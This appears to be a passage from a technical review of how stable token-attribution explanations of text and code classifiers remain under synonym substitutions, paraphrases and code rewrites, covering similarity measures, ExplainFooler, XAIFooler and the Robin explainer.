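The Jaccard index ignores the order within the top five. Rank correlation compares the order of all the matched tokens. Spearman's version uses the difference $d_i$ between each token's old and new rank, while Kendall's counts the pairs of tokens that keep their order ($C$) and those that reverse it ($D$):

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad \tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

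Both equal 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. They give the bottom of the list as much weight as the top, which is a problem for attributions because most tokens score close to zero. If the top six tokens of `mean` kept their exact ranks and the other 17 fell into random order, Spearman's correlation would average only 0.60.

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top. Researchers developed it to compare search results, and it also works when two lists share only some of their items. It calculates the overlap of the first one, two, three and more items, and takes a weighted average:

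$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d}\cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

$A_{:d}$ is the set of the first $d$ items in list $A$, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1. Whether the two top items match decides half the result at $p=0.5$ and a tenth at $p=0.9$. Burger and colleagues print a version of the formula that stops at the end of the list. Taken literally, it gives two identical five-item lists a score of only 0.41 at $p=0.9$, so a tester should check that the software returns 1 for identical lists.

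Tied scores can also distort the result. LIME often gives all but a few words a score of zero. If the software sorts these tied words by their position in the text, they come out in the same order in both explanations, which looks like agreement. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that sorting tied documents by identification number inflated the agreement between search results in the same way. They offer one version of rank-biased overlap in which tied items share a rank, and another that averages over every possible order. The first suits true zeros, and the second suits scores that are too close for a noisy explainer to separate.

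Two other measures use the scores themselves. Cosine similarity compares the pattern of the scores $\phi$ before the edit and $\phi'$ after it, and the largest single change looks for the token whose score moved most:

$$\cos(\phi,\phi')=\frac{\sum_i\phi_i\,\phi'_{m(i)}}{\lVert\phi\rVert\,\lVert\phi'\rVert},\qquad L_\infty=\max_i\big|\phi_i-\phi'_{m(i)}\big|$$

Here $m(i)$ is the new position of old token $i$. If the lengths $\lVert\phi\rVert$ and $\lVert\phi'\rVert$ include the unmatched tokens, any score on those tokens lowers the cosine.

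To see how the measures differ, suppose that before the edit `/` scores 0.40, `len` 0.20, `sum` 0.08, `xs` 0.06, `return` 0.04 and "average" 0.02, and that all other tokens score zero. The table shows three possible results of the edit, with Spearman's correlation calculated over these six tokens:

| After the edit | Jaccard, top five | Spearman | RBO, p = 0.5 | Cosine | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
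| `/` and `len` exchange scores | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| `return` and "average" exchange scores | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| every score halves | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The Jaccard index stays the same after the exchange at the top but changes sharply after the trivial one at the edge of the top five. Spearman's correlation has the same value for both. When every score halves, the classifier's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but of these measures, only the largest single change reflects this. Similarly, in Patel's census experiment, the scores shifted clearly but their order barely changed.

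Ranking tokens by absolute size ignores their signs, so signs need a separate check. If `len` went from 0.20 to −0.20, it would keep its rank but now count against the prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) introduced sign agreement, the share of the top $k$ tokens that appear in both lists with the same sign. In this example, sign agreement would be four out of five. A stricter version, signed rank agreement, also requires each token to have the same rank in both lists.

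### How the measure changes the verdict

Burger and colleagues tested how much the choice of similarity measure affects conclusions about an explainer. They used LIME to explain the predictions of DistilBERT, a small language model, on short tweets and on patients' descriptions of their symptoms. A search procedure replaced words with similar ones to change the explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same. An attempt succeeded if the similarity between the original and new explanations fell to a set threshold. They made 50 attempts for each combination of measure, threshold and dataset.

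They then recalculated the similarities with partial credit for synonyms. In an ordinary Jaccard index, replacing "vomit" with "puked" counts as losing one word and gaining another. The weighted index adds up how close each old word is in meaning to its replacement:

$$J_W(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\mathrm{Syn}\big(a,m(a)\big)}{|A\cup B|}$$

$m(a)$ is now the word that $a$ became. $\mathrm{Syn}$ is 1 for identical words and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and Burger and colleagues calculated it from word vectors trained on tweets. These are the success rates for the symptom descriptions at a threshold of 50% similarity:

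| Measure | Without synonym credit | With synonym credit |
|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (sum of rank differences) | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 8% | 0% |

LIME looks very fragile under the plain Jaccard index, but it resisted at least three quarters of the attacks when judged by rank-biased overlap. Burger and colleagues conclude that the standard Kendall and Jaccard measures are too sensitive and that rank-biased overlap is a better compromise. The arithmetic supports their conclusion about the Jaccard index, since replacing two of the top five words lowers it to 3/7, or 0.43, even if the new words receive exactly the same scores as the old ones.

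Their result for "Kendall" is weak evidence about Kendall's rank correlation, because their formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. If the top word of five drops to the bottom, all five positions differ and the similarity is zero. Kendall's correlation would be 0.2, since six of the ten pairs keep their order.

The recalculation covers attacks found using the unweighted measures. It shows that most of the Jaccard successes came from differences in spelling, but a search guided by the weighted index might find other weaknesses. When two five-word explanations differ only by a perfect synonym, the weighted index is 5/6 rather than 1, unless the denominator counts the matched pair as one word. The index could also give nearly full credit to a false replacement, such as "median" for "average".

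For code, the map shows that `xs` and `values` are the same variable, so they should count as a full match. Giving partial credit for synonyms would penalise the placeholder `VAR_0` because it has no everyday meaning. Partial credit makes more sense for comments, where a replacement word can differ slightly in meaning.

### Comparing lines, categories and concepts

Larger units are easier to match, because a line may still have an obvious counterpart after a rewrite changes every name in it. Larger units also reduce the effect of credit moving between neighbouring tokens that carry the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained a sentiment classifier with five random seeds and ranked the words by how much attention the model gave them. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring pairs. This figure compares different models on the same sentences, so it doesn't measure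 the effect of an edit, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact order of adjacent tokens.

Kamp and colleagues compared six explainers on the same sentences, first by individual tokens and then by short phrases such as "the ships". On a scale from 0.5 to 1, average agreement rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases. Random choices also scored higher on phrases (0.57) than on tokens (0.54), so chance explains part of the rise. The explainers achieved about 15% of the possible agreement above chance on tokens and 28% on phrases.

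Even this probably overstates the gain. The random choices were based on four tokens per sentence, whereas some explainers selected about seven, which makes overlap more likely. Integrated gradients agreed less with every other explainer than with a shuffled copy of its own scores, for both tokens and phrases.

Pooling can also hide systematic differences. One gradient method selected the noun in 1,951 determiner-noun phrases, and another selected the determiner in 899 of them. Phrase-level comparison counts both as selecting the same phrase. This may be harmless for "the ships", but in `mean` it would hide whether a method selected `/`, a risky operation, or `len`, a function that measures a list.

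Adding up the scores in each line can hide differences between tokens. In the example above, the `return` line scores 0.78 and the comment 0.02. If `/` and `len` exchange scores, both totals stay the same and the explanation looks stable. Scores with opposite signs can also cancel, as when two tokens at 0.3 and −0.3 give a line a total of zero, so testers should also report the sum of absolute scores. With only three lines in the function, two random explanations would agree on the most important line a third of the time.

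Adding up scores by syntax category shows changes between categories but not within them. The exchange lowers the operator `/` from 0.40 to 0.20 and raises the total for the names `len`, `sum` and `xs` from 0.34 to 0.54. An exchange between `len` and `sum` would not change the totals, because both are names. CodeQ, a method for explaining code models, uses categories like these to combine rationales from many programs.

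Some researchers group tokens by the model's internal vectors. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* sorts token vectors into 350 clusters and assigns each important token to one of them. This can separate different uses of the same spelling. The character `<` may compare two numbers, enclose a type or begin a block of PHP code, and matching by spelling would treat all three as equal. The drawback is that the clusters come from the model under test. If an edit moves a token to a different cluster, either the model now treats the token differently or the token was already near the boundary between two clusters.

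Explanations that score large units can also be unstable. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) scored whole turns of conversations to find those that had led a language model to an unsafe answer. Rewording the user's turns left their number and order unchanged, so the old and new scores were easy to match, but their rank correlation was only 0.419. In conversations where no turn was to blame, the rate of false attributions barely changed, from 26.6% to 27.0%. Reported alone, this second result would have made the method look almost unaffected by rewording.

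Explanations are also hard to compare when units repeat each other. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, score each part of a prompt by the information that only it provides, so two exact copies of an instruction both score zero in theory. By the same logic, a comment that only repeats its line of code would score zero, and so would the line, even if the model needs one of the two. Rewording the comment so that it no longer repeats the code could raise both scores. A tester who compares a comment with its code should therefore also remove both together and see whether the output changes.

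## What word edits and paraphrases do to explanations of text models

Comments are written in ordinary language, so experiments on reworded text are relevant to them. Most of these experiments used text classifiers, typically models that label film reviews as positive or negative. Researchers apply the same explainers to code, and the models are closely related. For example, CodeBERT has the same architecture as RoBERTa, a language model used in several of the experiments below.

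The effects may not be the same size in code models. Any word in a film review could be evidence for the label, whereas the comment in `mean` supplies only seven of the 23 input tokens, and the code may contain the same information. Replacing "average" changes one of the comment's six words but only one of the 23 tokens in the whole input. Experiments on text therefore suggest how scores can move between the words of a comment, but not how much of the score would move between the comment and the code.

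### Searched and random edits

Researchers either search for edits or choose them at random. A search tries many replacements and keeps the one that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted label. This estimates the worst case, which matters if someone wants to hide what a model relies on. Choosing any acceptable replacement at random estimates the typical case, which is closer to what happens when a programmer rewords a comment without thinking about explainers.

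A random replacement and the worst one found by a search can affect an explanation very differently, even when the explainer is fairly stable. Suppose there are 50 possible replacements, and the rank correlation between the old and new explanations is normally distributed with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A random replacement gives a correlation of 0.8 on average, but the worst of the 50 gives about 0.58. A search over more candidates would find an even lower value.

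### ExplainFooler

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, introduced a search called ExplainFooler. It works on one sentence at a time:

1. Remove each word in turn, and rank the words by how much the model's output changes.
2. Take the most important word and find its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together.
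3. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech or change the meaning too much. Leave common function words alone, and never change the same word twice.
4. Discard any replacement that changes the predicted label.
5. Explain each remaining sentence, and keep the one whose explanation differs most from the original.
6. Move on to the next word, and stop once half the words have changed.

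For step 5, Sinha and colleagues tried two measures. One is the ordinary distance between the two lists of scores. The other is the shift in the "location of mass", the average position of the attribution in the sentence:

$$\mathrm{LOM}(\phi)=\frac{\sum_t t\,\phi_t}{\sum_t\phi_t}$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the score of the word at position $t$. The formula is unstable when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. If the words at positions 1 and 10 score 0.30 and −0.29, the location of mass is −260, and changing the second score to −0.28 moves it to −125. The distance measure doesn't have this problem, and on film reviews it usually led to larger changes in the order of the words.

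The table shows the average rank correlation between integrated-gradients explanations before and after the edits. The sentences come from film reviews in SST-2, a dataset that most of the later studies also use. DistilBERT is a smaller version of the language model BERT.

| Words changed | DistilBERT, searched | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, searched | RoBERTa, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
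| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores on every run, so none of the drop from 1 comes from sampling noise. In the first row, random replacements alone produce more than half of the drop. Sinha and colleagues set negative correlations to zero before averaging, so the true averages may be lower. The gap between searched and random edits is smaller on a coarser measure, the share of words in the top half of the ranking that stay there. For DistilBERT with up to 10% of words changed, this share was 0.77 after searched edits and 0.81 after random ones, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

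The search preserves the predicted label but allows its probability to change. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick", and the model's confidence that the review was negative fell from 0.98 to 0.57. Across the film reviews, DistilBERT's average confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four replacements, so the explanations before and after the edits were for different outputs. RoBERTa's explanations also changed, although its average confidence stayed at 0.98, which suggests that falling confidence was not the only cause.

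Sinha and colleagues also tested a BERT model trained on examples designed to fool it. With up to 10% of words changed, its correlation was 0.53 after searched edits and 0.73 after random ones, lower than for the other two models. They did not test an ordinary BERT model, so the training may not explain the lower correlations.

### Edits compared with LIME's own noise

ExplainFooler had a similar effect on LIME, but part of it may come from LIME's variation between runs. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) criticise Sinha and colleagues for using only 500 samples per explanation, which exaggerates this variation. They also object to edits that replace the top-ranked words, since these naturally change the explanation.

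The XAIFooler search leaves the top-ranked words unchanged and uses 1,500 to 4,500 samples. It may change up to a tenth of the words, or up to three words in a short text. In one description of symptoms, it replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The word "joint", from "joint pain", then fell from third to eleventh in the explanation's ranking, although the model's predicted diagnosis was still peptic ulcers.

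They compared this search with random replacements and with LIME's variation on unchanged text. For DistilBERT, these shares of the top words stayed at the top:

| Texts | Average length | Top words counted | Text unchanged | Random edits | Searched edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 tokens | 5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 tokens | 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
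| Sentences labelled for gender bias | 11 tokens | 2 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

On long reviews, random edits changed the top five no more than LIME's own noise did. Without the unchanged-text column, researchers might have attributed the whole loss to the edits. On the shortest texts, random edits changed the top five almost as much as searched edits did. Three words are more than a quarter of such a text, and the random edits also preserved its meaning less well, with a similarity score of 0.81 against 0.89 for the searched edits. Code comments are often this short, so even casual rewording could change an explanation by more than the explanation method's own noise.

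Results also depend on the explainer. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) proposed an explainer called XPROB and tested stability without a search, by generating similar sentences with different adjectives and food nouns. Across these sentences, the predictions of a Yelp review classifier barely varied, and XPROB's scores for each word stayed similar.

Other searches confirm that the worst case occurs in more than one model. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) found edits that considerably changed explanations on five datasets, with six model architectures for each. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022), Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues used language models to propose replacements that fit the context. They measure the change in the explanation relative to the change in the text,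 so a large change in the explanation counts for less if the text also changes a lot.

### Misspellings, synonyms, word endings and deletions

Atmakuri and colleagues compared four kinds of edit on the same 872 film-review sentences, using RoBERTa and integrated gradients. They counted an edit as successful if the predicted label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the edit fell below a threshold.

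| Edit | Average number of words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different word ending | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The deletion figure comes from a greedy search that kept removing words until it succeeded or reached its limit. Deleting one word succeeded for 7% of sentences, and deleting two succeeded for 65 of 755, or about 9%. Atmakuri and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients is largely robust to deletion.

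The comparison is unfair, however, because they misspelled the highest-scoring word but deleted the lowest-scoring words. Deleting a word that contributes almost nothing should leave the explanation almost unchanged. The low success rate is reassuring about the explainer, but it does not show that deletions generally have little effect on explanations. Deleting "average" from the comment in `mean` could change the explanation much more than deleting "the".

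With misspellings, the similarity between the explanations fell below 0.6 for about 770 of the 872 sentences. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that the misspelled word's score spread to other words. The model may actually rely less on a word it no longer recognises, but part of the change may come from how word scores are calculated. A misspelling such as "astoumding" can split into more tokens than "astounding", and averaging the token scores then lowers the word's score.

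Suitable synonyms were also hard to find. Atmakuri and colleagues first used the thesaurus WordNet, which turned "last year's taxes" into "endure year's taxes". They then used BERT to fill in a blank, but its suggestions were often unrelated to the original word. Finally, they chose word vectors of the kind ExplainFooler uses, which gave replacements such as "resplendent" for "gorgeous".

All these success rates also depend on the threshold and the similarity measure, as Burger and colleagues showed in 2025.

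### Limiting the change in probability

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, also searched for harmful synonyms, but required the model's output score to stay nearly the same. Their test looks for the altered text $\tilde x$ that changes the order of importance most:

$$\arg\max_{\tilde x}\ \mathcal D\big(m(x),m(\tilde x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |s_y(x)-s_y(\tilde x)|\le\tau,\quad \lVert x-\tilde x\rVert_0\le k$$

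Here $m$ is the ranking of the tokens, $\mathcal D$ is the difference between two rankings, and $s_y$ is the model's score for its original prediction. That score can change by at most $\tau$, and at most $k$ tokens can be replaced. With a small $\tau$, the test would reject the "exasperating flick" example because the model's confidence fell too far.

The search starts with the highest-ranked token, picks the synonym that changes the ranking most, and continues until it reaches one of the limits. The final stability score is Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings. The table gives results for BERT on film reviews (SST-2), Yelp reviews and news articles, with 200 texts from each. The last column shows how much the model's performance on film reviews drops when the highest-ranked tokens are removed.

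| Explainer | Stability, film reviews | Stability, Yelp | Stability, news | Drop after removal, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 | 0.371 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 | 0.420 |
| Occlusion (replaces one token at a time) | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.609 | 0.498 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.115 | 0.562 |
| Random scores | −0.343 | −0.254 | −0.392 | 0.202 |

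The row for random scores shows how the search itself lowers the correlation. Two unrelated random rankings have an average correlation of zero, but the search selects pairs with unusually low correlation, so the average falls well below zero. The same can happen with LIME because it draws a new random sample for each candidate text, and the search may select an unlucky sample rather than a harmful synonym. LIME's near-zero score on Yelp therefore probably reflects both the edits and LIME's own sampling noise.

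LIME was the least stable of the four explainers, yet removing its top tokens hurt the model most, which is usually a sign that an explainer found tokens the model needs. Removal has a drawback, though, because a text with missing words is unlike the model's training data. Yin and colleagues accept that a low stability score could come from either the model or the explainer, so a low score alone does not discredit the explainer.

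### Random synonyms and the Explanation Stability Score

Sakib and colleagues measured stability in 2026 without searching for harmful edits. Their Explanation Stability Score (ESS) is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of two sentences with the same label:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\phi(x_1^{(i)}),\,\phi(x_2^{(i)})\big)$$

$N$ is the number of pairs. Their "paraphrases" are sentences in which each word has a 20% chance of being replaced by a WordNet synonym, so they may contain the kind of error that led Atmakuri and colleagues to reject WordNet. On the SST-2 test sentences, the score fell for all three models:

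| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.1995 | 0.1792 | 10% |
| BERT | 0.1097 | 0.0945 | 14% |
| DistilBERT | 0.0061 | 0.0053 | 13% |

For BERT, the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.021) but small. A cosine of 0.1097 corresponds to an angle of 83.7 degrees between the two lists of scores, and 0.0945 corresponds to 84.6 degrees. At 90 degrees the lists would be unrelated, so the explanations were almost unrelated before the edit and moved less than one degree further apart.

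In Sakib and colleagues' results, paraphrasing lowered DistilBERT's score about as much as BERT's in relative terms. They describe DistilBERT's explanations as more robust, but the absolute fall was tiny because the score started close to zero.

A more basic problem is that the ESS never compares a sentence with its own paraphrase, so the average over pairs of different sentences could stay the same even if every explanation changed completely. The explainer also used only 100 model evaluations per sentence, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 KernelSHAP normally uses for an input as short as `mean`. Without repeated runs on the same sentences, nobody can tell how much of each explanation was noise.

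### Rewording whole messages

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* tested rewording on a larger scale by paraphrasing every user message in a conversation. The explainer, MTAG-Probe, is a separate neural network trained to find which messages, and which passages within them, led to an unsafe reply. The paper scored it against labelled evidence using F1, which combines the share of the probe's selections that are correct with the share of the evidence it finds.

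| Unit | F1 before | F1 after | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 61.9 | 46.9 | −15.0 (−21.5 to −8.9) |
| Passage within a message | 91.4 | 88.0 | −3.4 (−6.7 to 0.0) |

The researchers conclude that rewording makes it harder to choose the right message, but that finding the right passage within a message remains fairly reliable. The drop in performance on messages is convincing, and their ranking changed too. The evidence that passage selection is stable is weaker. In a related part of the test data, 82.4% of the scorable characters counted as evidence, so a method that marked everything would reach an F1 of about 90. The network could therefore score 88 after rewording even if it selected considerably different characters.

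The labels add another uncertainty because the researchers kept them unchanged after paraphrasing. They had created the labels by replacing a message or passage with neutral text, replaying the conversation and checking whether the replies became less unsafe. If a reworded message no longer contributed to the unsafe reply, MTAG-Probe would lose points for correctly not flagging it. The drop was also measured on a network trained to locate evidence, so LIME and integrated gradients may respond differently to the same rewording.

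Changes in grammar have received less attention than changes in vocabulary. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested rephrasings, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, on models that generate text. Their explainer, HETA, combines the flow of information through the model, the curvature of its output and the effect of masking each token. They report that it remained stable while existing explainers did not.

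### Where evidence is missing

Replacement is the best-studied edit, and the only one for which replacements found by search have been compared directly with random ones. The main evidence on deletion concerns words to which the explainer had assigned low importance. Little is known about how explanations change when random words are deleted from a comment.

The evidence on inserting words comes from a special case. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) studies models in which one part selects a rationale and another predicts the label from it. The attack searches for trigger words that change the rationale in any text where they appear but leave the prediction the same. Because these words are chosen to change the rationale, the attack provides little evidence about what happens when a programmer adds a harmless remark to a comment.

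There is even less evidence about how back-translation affects explanations, although it resembles natural rewording more closely than single-word edits do. Studies of data augmentation use it to improve classifiers, not to test explanations. *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (2020) translated each English sentence into German and back into six English versions. *EDA* (2019) tested synonym replacement and random insertion, deletion and swapping. It found that all four improved accuracy, and it checked whether the altered sentences kept their labels. Neither accuracy nor unchanged labels can establish whether the model still relies on the same words. The findings from the synonym experiments can't be extended to back-translation, because it can change several words, their order and the length of a comment at once.

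## What renaming and restructuring do to explanations of code models

Code allows a stricter test than film reviews or tweets, because a tester can compile and run a rewritten program to check that it still does the same thing. In *Robin*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) begin with a short C program that they describe as testing two strings for equality, though it checks whether the strings contain the same letters in any order. They rename only its variables, so that `if(m==n)` becomes `if(Q==cc3)`, for example.

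The classifier TBCNN, which predicts what a program does, put both versions in the same category. An explainer that deletes features and measures the effect on the prediction then identified the five most important features of each version. Only one feature appeared in both lists, which gives a Jaccard index of 1/9, or 0.11.

Li and colleagues blame the explainer and call the result an erroneous interpretation. The classifier could also have caused part of the change. One of the two input strings had been renamed `shuchu`, Chinese for "output", which may have misled the classifier.

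### How Robin trains an explainer

LIME and KernelSHAP build the explanation for each input from scratch. Robin instead trains one neural network to explain all of a classifier's inputs. This explainer, which Li and colleagues call an interpreter, copies the classifier's early layers and replaces the final ones with layers that mark each feature as important or unimportant. In the main experiments, it marks ten features per program as important.

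Nobody knows which ten features are correct, so the explainer can't be trained on right answers. Instead, its selections are evaluated using two more networks, called approximators, which have the same structure as the classifier. One receives only the selected features and the other only the rest. If the selection is good, the first should predict the label well and the second should predict it badly. Both approximators are trained on incomplete programs, so such inputs are less unlike their training data than the original classifier's.

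Training alternates between two steps:

$$\min_{A_s,A_u}\,(L_s+L_u)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{E}\,(L_s-L_u+L_{\text{diff}})$$

$E$ is the explainer. $L_s$ is the prediction error of $A_s$, the approximator that receives the selected features, and $L_u$ is the error of $A_u$, which receives the others. In the first step, both approximators learn to predict as well as they can. In the second, the explainer changes its selection to help $A_s$ and hinder $A_u$. The last term penalises it for selecting different features after a rewrite:

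$$L_{\text{diff}}=1-\frac{1}{N m}\sum_{i,j}\frac{|E(x_i)\cap E(x_{i,+j})|}{|E(x_i)\cup E(x_{i,+j})|}$$

$N$ is the number of programs, $m$ the number of rewrites of each, and $x_{i,+j}$ the $j$-th rewrite of program $x_i$. If the explainer selected `/` and `len` in `mean`, and `/` and `sum` in a rewritten copy, the two sets would share one of three distinct features, and the pair would contribute a loss of 0.67.

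To produce the rewrites, Li and colleagues list a program's style attributes, which cover its layout, names, syntax and semantics. They pick four attributes at random and change each to an equivalent form, for instance by removing a global declaration. They discard any rewrite that changes the predicted label.

The final stage uses mixup, a form of data augmentation that blends two training examples:

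$$x_{\text{mix}}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)\,x_{i',+j},\qquad y_{\text{mix}}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)\,y_{i',+j}$$

Here $x_{i',+j}$ is a rewrite of a randomly chosen program, $y$ is a label and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.7 and the programs are by Ann and Bob, the blend counts as 70% Ann's and 30% Bob's. The blend is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any compilable program. Li and colleagues use these blends to adjust the explainer while keeping the approximators fixed.

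### Stability scores and where they come from

Li and colleagues tested Robin on two classifiers. DL-CAIS predicts which of 204 authors wrote a C++ program, and TBCNN predicts which of 104 exercises a C program solves. They compared Robin with LIME, with LEMNA (a relative of LIME for security models), and with the deletion method from the string example, which Zou and colleagues had developed for vulnerability detectors. The scores are average Jaccard indices between the ten features selected before and after rewriting:

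| Explainer | Authorship (DL-CAIS) | Exercise (TBCNN) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| LEMNA | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| LIME | 0.059 | 0.096 |
| Zou and colleagues' method | 0.368 | 0.385 |
| Robin | 0.928 | 0.527 |

A score of 0.928 means about 9.6 shared features out of ten, and 0.527 means about 6.9. Zou and colleagues' method kept between five and six in both tasks, while LIME kept one or two.

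Li and colleagues summarise the table by calling Robin 15.87 times more robust than the other explainers. That figure is the average of six ratios, one for each rival explainer on each classifier. LEMNA's near-zero score on authorship makes one of these ratios 59, which inflates the average. Robin's score is 2.5 times that of Zou and colleagues' method on authorship and 1.4 times on exercises.

Li and colleagues attribute the low scores for LIME and LEMNA to variation between runs, but they don't report how much the explanations vary between runs on unchanged code, so the effect of the rewriting itself is unknown. LIME also failed a more basic test, in which the authorship classifier gave its original answer less often with only the ten features LIME had selected than with ten random features.

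Robin has two devices designed to increase stability, the penalty $L_{\text{diff}}$ and mixup. Li and colleagues removed each in turn, and then both:

| Version of Robin | Authorship | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| Without the penalty | 0.918 | 0.519 |
| Without mixup | 0.917 | 0.503 |
| Without either | 0.907 | 0.493 |

Together the two devices add only 0.020 on authorship and 0.034 on exercises. Without them, Robin keeps 96% of its lead over Zou and colleagues' method on authorship and 76% on exercises. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from using one trained network for every program. Its weights are fixed, it draws no random samples, and it has learned patterns that many programs share. It also takes 1.7 milliseconds per program on the authorship task, compared with about a minute for LIME and nearly three minutes for Zou and colleagues' method.

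*Interpreters for GNN Based Vulnerability Detection Are We There Yet* (2023) compared explainers for vulnerability detectors, and its results fit this reading. Explainers that don't start from scratch for each input gave more consistent results for similar vulnerabilities.

The number of selected features matters less. When Robin selected 50 features instead of 10 on the authorship task, its score fell from 0.928 to 0.884. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra features contribute less to the prediction and are harder to identify reliably.

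### Stable explanations that may not be faithful

Li and colleagues checked whether the selected features matter by giving the classifier only those ten features and recording how often it repeated its original prediction. On the authorship task, it did so for 28 of 204 programs (13.7%) with Robin's features and 68 (33.3%) with the features from Zou and colleagues' method.

An approximator trained on the selected features matched the classifier's original predictions 92.7% of the time for Robin and 69.6% for Zou and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of high fidelity, but the approximator is a different network from the classifier. The explainer also sees the complete program before selecting features, so the selection itself can reveal the answer. If it always selected `/` in Ann's programs and `len` in Bob's, an approximator could learn to tell the two authors apart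 even if the classifier used neither token.

The 13.7% figure is also inconclusive, because a classifier trained on complete programs may respond oddly to ten isolated features. But Zou and colleagues' method had the same disadvantage and did better.

Li and colleagues also replaced the recurrent layers of DL-CAIS, which process the input in sequence, with convolutional layers or with a plain multilayer network. The results for all four classifiers show a pattern that they do not discuss:

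| Classifier | Robin's stability | Same prediction from the classifier | Same prediction from the approximator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL-CAIS, recurrent | 0.928 | 13.7% | 92.7% |
| TBCNN | 0.527 | 20.7% | 83.7% |
| DL-CAIS, convolutional | 0.492 | 40.7% | 99.5% |
| DL-CAIS, multilayer | 0.330 | 63.2% | 97.1% |

Across four classifiers, the more stable Robin's selections were, the less often they led the classifier to repeat its own prediction. That is too few classifiers to establish a trade-off, but judging Robin by stability alone would have favored the explanations that reproduced the prediction least often.

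Robin's lead over Zou and colleagues' method also nearly disappears on the multilayer version (0.330 against 0.306). The comparison with LIME and LEMNA needs more caution there, because LIME's stability score is the same to four decimal places on the recurrent and multilayer versions, and so is LEMNA's. That would be an odd coincidence for two different classifiers.

### When rewriting removes the evidence

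Robin's rewrites change coding style, which an authorship classifier is supposed to recognise. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) tested seven models by renaming variables and functions and reordering statements. Two models trained to treat such variants as equivalent were much harder to mislead than the others, so ordinary authorship models evidently rely on names and statement order to some extent.

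Suppose Ann always declares her variables globally, and a rewrite makes them local. The classifier may still identify Ann as the author from the way she writes loops. A faithful explanation should then highlight the loops instead of the declarations, but Robin's penalty trains the explainer to keep its selection the same.

The penalty formula also doesn't match a renamed variable with its old name. The explainer can therefore improve its score by selecting only features that the rewriting never changes, whether or not the classifier relies on them. This could account for some of the 0.928 on authorship.

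The problem is less severe for TBCNN because the rewritten program still solves the same exercise. Names can still help with that task. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes them as useful signals that are not guaranteed to be correct. When the researchers changed identifiers but not what the programs did, the models' conclusions sometimes changed. If a classifier relied on a helpful name, its explanation should change when that name is removed.

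Keeping only rewrites that leave the label unchanged does not solve this, because the evidence for the label can still change. Li and colleagues do not report how many rewrites they dropped because the label changed.

*Intelligent Coding Systems Should Write Programs with Justifications* (2025) proposes a similar penalty for written explanations, rewarding a model when it justifies two equivalent programs in the same way. Because a model could earn that reward by repeating a wrong justification, the proposal also separately compares justifications with the program's formal behaviour. Robin does not make this comparison.

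### Clusters of internal representations

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* uses a method called Code Concept Analysis, which groups token vectors into 350 clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. One cluster might contain comparison operators, another the names of mathematical functions such as `abs` and `max`. To test stability, the researchers rewrote the code, clustered the vectors again and checked how far the clusters had changed.

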